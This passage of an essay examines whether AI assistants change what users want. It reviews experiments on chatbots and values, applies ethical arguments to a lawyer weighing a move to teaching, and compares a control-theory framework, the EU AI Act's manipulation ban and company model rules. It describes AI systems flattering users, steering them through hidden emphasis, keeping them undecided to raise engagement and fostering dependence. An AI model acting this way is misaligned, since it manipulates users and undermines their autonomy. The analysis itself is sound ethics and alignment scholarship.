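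After each piece of advice, the participants filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. Compared with people who had only read a text, those who had talked to a chatbot shifted between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations toward personal interests, such as achievement, and away from social ones. The shift had almost disappeared after the next task, which involved no AI. The chatbot seems to have changed which values people had in mind, rather than giving them new ones. The conversations also took longer than the reading, so the extra time spent thinking may explain some of the effect.

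The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Teng and colleagues prompted a chatbot to change people's moral judgements. Five-minute chats produced changes that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. But a judgement about a particular moral question is different from a general ranking of values, so we can't directly compare how long the two effects lasted.

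Other studies deal with how chatbots affect people's relationships. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found that *sycophantic* advice, which flatters people or agrees with them too readily, made people less inclined to act generously in conflicts with others. Ibrahim and colleagues found that repeated exposure to such advice made people less satisfied with human interaction. These findings are about intentions and feelings. They suggest how a chatbot could gradually change how much people want each other's company, but they don't show that it does.

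Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One version had no information about them, another could draw on their earlier conversations, and a third had information from a survey they had filled in. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot and their view of its competence changed mostly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalised. Personalisation did affect their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. In an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, personalisation had no effect on users' social and emotional health, although it made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend.

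*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the case of the woman with the AI assistant. Working with OpenAI, the researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human about them.

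| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose AI before | Would choose AI after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% |

The share of all participants who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. The group with non-personal topics hardly changed, so using ChatGPT every day was not enough to produce the shift. People were also more likely to choose AI afterwards if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings. But this is only a correlation, and people who were already growing fond of ChatGPT may have told it more about their feelings.

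This is direct evidence of a change in stated preferences, although new beliefs may explain part of the change. In two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, people talked about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. Those who had talked to the AI also found it more supportive than they had expected. Someone who learns that a chatbot is a better listener than she thought may choose it more often without caring less about her friends.

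Shi and colleagues relied on what people said they would do and didn't observe whom they actually turned to. They also measured preferences only at the end of the 28 days, so we don't know whether the changes would have faded after a month without ChatGPT or grown over a year of use. Akbulut and colleagues also note that earlier research on personalised chatbots covered only short periods. None of these experiments lasted nearly as long as the year over which the woman's tastes changed.

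Recommender feeds have been around for longer, but outsiders can rarely test them. Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that changes to recommender algorithms can affect people's moods, beliefs and preferences. They also report that companies have had to demote angry posts and clickbait, as we would expect if their systems had learned to exploit people's reactions. Supply and demand could also explain why such posts spread. Researchers would need access to the systems to settle the matter, and a company has little reason to help them look for something that would damage its reputation.

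A company could run a much better test by randomly giving new users one of two assistants, one trained to maximise time online and the other to help people do what they had planned for the month. After a year, both groups would stop using the assistants for several weeks, and the company would then offer everyone the same choice of ways to spend their evenings. If those who had used the first assistant still chose to spend more evenings online than the other group, and information about their options didn't change their minds, this would be strong evidence that the assistant had changed what they wanted.

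## What the arguments require of AI systems

If a company ran this test and found that its assistant changed what people wanted, it would still have to decide which changes to prevent. It could hardly prevent them all, because people often ask an assistant to help them work out what they want.

Suppose Nadia, a lawyer who works seventy hours a week, asks an assistant whether she should leave her firm to teach part-time. She is unsure, and how the assistant answers will affect what she comes to want. She will probably warm to teaching if it begins with her tiredness and describes free afternoons, and to staying if it begins with the cases she is proudest of. Every sentence could be true in both answers, and she might be glad of whichever life she ended up with.

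### Nadia's question under each view

On the welfare view, the assistant should steer Nadia toward the life that will go better for her, and it may do this by choosing what to emphasize without telling her. The view gives clear guidance on anything that matters in both lives, such as whether her hours are damaging her health, but much less on which life to choose. As a lawyer she would care most about winning cases, and as a teacher about her afternoons, so she may rank the two lives in opposite orders under her earlier and later preferences.

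Defenders of the autonomy view would object to the hidden emphasis even if it led Nadia to the better life. They would let the assistant recommend teaching if it gave its reasons. On Colburn's standard, the advice should still work if the assistant added that it had talked mostly about her tiredness because she mentioned it first. Whether they should object to vivid description is less clear. An account of a teacher's ordinary Tuesday appeals to her feelings, but she may need it to imagine a life she has never had.

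Rawls's argument from commitment matters if Nadia is devoted to something. Suppose she has promised to see a client through a long asylum case. The assistant must not try to weaken her loyalty to him merely because she would be more content without it, though it may remind her that she also loves her sister. If she is just tired of a job she never much cared about, the argument adds little.

The argument from responsibility for ends does not favor either law or teaching. Nadia will have to live on whatever she earns, and Rawls thinks this is fair only if she can adjust her aims to her income. So the assistant should tell her what she would have to give up for a quieter life, and it must not damage her ability to reconsider, for example by making her so dependent on it that she stops discussing the decision with anyone else.

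The original position is better suited to judging a company's policy than to judging a single conversation. People in that position, who don't know whether they are ambitious or contemplative, would have reason to reject a rule that let companies quietly steer everyone toward one kind of life, but they could accept a rule that let assistants give frank opinions.

Liberal neutrality applies to governments. An assistant run by a public careers service could warn Nadia about her blood pressure, since she needs her health whichever life she chooses, but it could not recommend teaching on the grounds that quiet lives are better. A monastery could offer an assistant that openly argued that quiet lives are better, since it is not a government.

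The objection from unequal power concerns the assistant's effect on everyone who asks, taken together. As in Benn and Lazar's election example, a small change in the assistant's wording could lead thousands of people to resign, though none of them could show that the wording was the reason. A republican would object to the company having this power even if the company never misused it, and would want outsiders to be able to inspect and correct the system.

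The arguments come closest to agreeing that it is wrong for an assistant to keep Nadia undecided because undecided people use it more. She is worse off, she doesn't know what is holding her back, and hardly anyone would accept a public rule that allowed it. But neutrality doesn't apply to a private company, and the argument from commitment applies only if her indecision makes her lose something she is devoted to. None of the arguments gives a general objection to an assistant that asks what she cares about, corrects her mistakes about teachers' pay and offers an opinion with its reasons. They disagree about well-meant nudges. If teaching would suit her better and the assistant hides its emphasis for that reason, the nudge is acceptable on the welfare view but not on the autonomy view.

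### Can an assistant advise her without influencing her?

Nadia is partly asking what to value, so an assistant could not advise her well if a cautious developer barred it from influencing users' values. If it refused to answer, her colleagues, who had chosen to stay, would influence her instead.

Even asking Nadia questions may change what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research suggesting that people often form their preferences when someone asks about them, so those preferences depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or price them. People also tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if their earlier preferences were weak or uncertain, as Nadia's are. A plain list of advantages and disadvantages would therefore influence her too, through its order and what it left out.

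None of the arguments requires the assistant to have no influence, so the dilemma is less serious than it looks. A wise friend would probably change Nadia's mind about something, which is one reason to ask a friend. The autonomy view requires that she be able to examine and resist the influence. The assistant can help by telling her which way it leans, what would make it lean the other way, and what it doesn't know about her.

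This doesn't fully solve the problem, since no adviser can mention everything and Nadia can't examine a consideration that never comes up. Developers are in a better position to check, because they could put her question to the system many times, mentioning her tiredness first in half of the versions and her proudest case first in the others. If the recommendation changed with the order, the system would be responding to her phrasing rather than her circumstances. The test wouldn't show which recommendation was right, but it would reveal an influence that is hard to defend on any view.

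### Standards that fit the system's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should stop treating the satisfaction of users' preferences as the goal. When a person's preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what satisfying them requires. Developers who pursue this goal also have to assume that a single number can represent how much she values each outcome, but some of her values may have no common scale, as Rawls thought was true of the gardener's life and the racer's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that developers can learn such numbers for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade one value against another, but Nadia's choice is not a narrow task.

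They propose that each system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant would aim at the ideal of a good assistant, and more specialised systems would have other standards. For example, a recruitment agency's system might openly promote the agency's vacancies, while a general assistant would owe Nadia a more even-handed answer. This is attractive partly because she would know what kind of influence to expect from each.

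This is difficult because the assistant's role is new. A careers counsellor may see Nadia three or four times, but an assistant may talk to her every day for years while also talking to millions of other people. Norms for counsellors may not be strict enough for an assistant, so the stakeholders would have to write new ones, and they would face the same disagreement about well-meant nudges. Companies would also have more money than users in the negotiation and understand their systems much better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualist methods, which look for principles that people with different values could agree to. Such a method could exclude bargaining power, as the original position does, but it would then identify what people would agree to under fairer conditions, which may differ from what they actually agree to.

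### Limits on how preferences develop

*Constructive Alignment* takes a different approach, which borrows from control theory, the study of how to keep a changing system within set limits, as a thermostat does with a room. Here the changing system includes the user. At each step t, the model keeps track of the state of the world (x), the person's preferences (θ) and her beliefs (b). The AI system takes an action (a) within an interaction that its designers have arranged (m), which covers such things as how it presents options and asks for information. Together these determine how likely each possible next state is:

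(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

The model resembles the one by Carroll and colleagues in which a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Unlike that model, it includes beliefs and separates the system's actions from its designers' decisions. It also divides preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, the commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. The system tries to increase the person's well-being, as the system estimates it, over the whole period, but only in ways that meet five criteria.

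| Criterion | What the system must do | An example for Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between the layers of her preferences below a limit | Not encourage her to work longer hours for her family's sake if the hours are harming her family |
| Reflective endorsement | Keep her dissatisfaction, judged by her preferences at the end, below a limit | Avoid a decision she will wish she had made differently |
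| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences close to those she would have had under some baseline | Not move her much further than a human counsellor would |
| Epistemic integrity | Not increase the factual errors that affect her preferences | Not exaggerate how much free time teachers have |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open, especially when it is unsure what she wants | Suggest unpaid leave before a resignation |

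*Constructive Alignment* calls these criteria meta-preferences, but they are limits that designers impose on the system, and Nadia need not share them.

Bounded influence is the criterion that deals most directly with preference shaping. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences we would expect Nadia to have at time t with the assistant and those we would expect under the baseline. The criterion sets two limits:

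Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

A baseline can catch slow changes. The evening-planning assistant changed the woman's tastes only slightly each week, but their distance from the baseline would have kept growing.

The criterion measures how much the assistant influences Nadia, but not how. Suppose one excellent conversation raises her liking for teaching by 4 points on a 100-point scale, and it stays there. If the total limit B is 20 and the company measures the distance once a week, the weekly distances add up to 20 in the fifth week and exceed the limit in the sixth, even though the assistant has done nothing since. Four points gained by hidden emphasis would count the same. The other criteria don't reliably distinguish the two cases either. Hidden emphasis can consist entirely of truths, so it may pass the test of epistemic integrity, and reflective endorsement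 relies on the preferences Nadia has at the end, which the emphasis may have produced. An assistant could even improve her inner coherence by quietly eliminating her ambition, at least until it reached the limit on influence.

*Constructive Alignment* leaves others to choose the limits, the measure of distance and the baseline. It treats these choices as partly moral and says designers should make them openly. It also concedes that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. The framework is therefore more useful for stating what a company has decided to allow than for making that decision.

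### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. The text of Article 5(1)(a) appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which explain how the Commission interprets it but do not bind the courts. The ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
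2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The conditions about technique and informed decisions reflect the autonomy view, and the condition about harm reflects the welfare view. Because the ban applies only when all these conditions are met, it doesn't cover influences that only one of the views condemns. If the assistant tricked Nadia into a teaching career that suited her, it wouldn't breach the ban, because it wouldn't cause significant harm. The European Commission gives a similar example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help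 people stop smoking. It places the chatbot outside the ban because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The ban also doesn't cover an assistant that openly persuades Nadia, with accurate information, to make a choice that turns out badly.

The ban doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. The Commission recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because those techniques earn good ratings, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues described. But the Commission does not count manipulation as purposeful if it is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

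Consent also affects whether an influence is manipulative. In the Commission's view, a system that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language is not manipulative if it is open about them and the user freely agrees. The same distinction applies between the carpenter who knowingly swallows the pill and the one who unknowingly drinks it in his coffee.

It is less clear whether the ban would help the woman whose evenings moved online. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly, and its examples of harmful systems include a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. But the ban does not cover an appealing companion that keeps people engaged without causing serious harm or unhealthy dependence, so it probably would not help the woman if she has only exchanged some dinners for videos.

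The ban also concerns behaviour more than preferences. The Commission does include subliminal techniques that affect how people form values and opinions, but a change in Nadia's values would fall under the ban only if it also distorted her behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* considers the criterion of affecting how people form values and opinions highly subjective and potentially difficult to apply.

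Other European rules fill some of the gaps. Consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so it might cover an assistant that misled Nadia into buying a retraining course, though not one that only changed how she felt about her work. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. This ban comes closest to addressing the concern about unequal power, but it doesn't cover people whose only vulnerability is loneliness.

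Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The extension of Lovett's account implies that such fines could reduce a company's power over its users, but so far the threat has been weak. The rules on enforcement did not apply until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any action under them.

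The report also records that most of the member states consulted saw no need yet to change the list of banned practices, since they had so little experience of it. In July 2026 the EU nevertheless added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The reasons given in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) for amending Article 5 concern only such material, not the manipulation of preferences.

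### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

AI companies also write rules for their own systems, and some of these are stricter than the European ban because they apply even without significant harm. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should behave and why, and which the company uses in training. Under the constitution, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. The constitution also includes a test: if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

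These rules mostly reflect the autonomy view, and the last is close to Colburn's standard. They would let Claude tell Nadia what it thinks but not steer her secretly for her own good. The constitution also draws on other arguments. It says Claude should care about users' long-term well-being and be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. Because Claude talks to so many people, it should also be wary of promoting its own views, which is a concern about power.

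The test of comfortable disclosure works only if Claude can tell how it is influencing someone. Training might have given Claude a slight tendency to dwell on whatever users complain about, without Anthropic or Claude noticing. Claude could then describe its advice to Nadia sincerely and still leave out what had influenced her. Written rules also don't guarantee that training will match them. Sharma and colleagues found that a model for scoring Claude's answers did little to discourage answers that took over users' judgements.

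The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tell its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. This too reflects the autonomy view, and it forbids an assistant to favour teaching because of its own ideas about how people should live. But an assistant that merely follows the order in which Nadia mentioned things has no agenda, and it may steer her just as far. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance on supporting users' ties to other people and not encouraging isolation. That addresses the woman's loss of her friends more directly than a rule against manipulation, since no single suggestion the assistant made to her was manipulative.

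The companies can rewrite these documents whenever they like, and users have no vote on them. Pettit would therefore say that Nadia still depends on the company's goodwill, however good its rules are. Outside inspectors could reduce that dependence by testing each model against its maker's published rules. The inspectors would also need to follow users for months, because an assistant could obey the rules in every conversation and still gradually change what someone wants from life.
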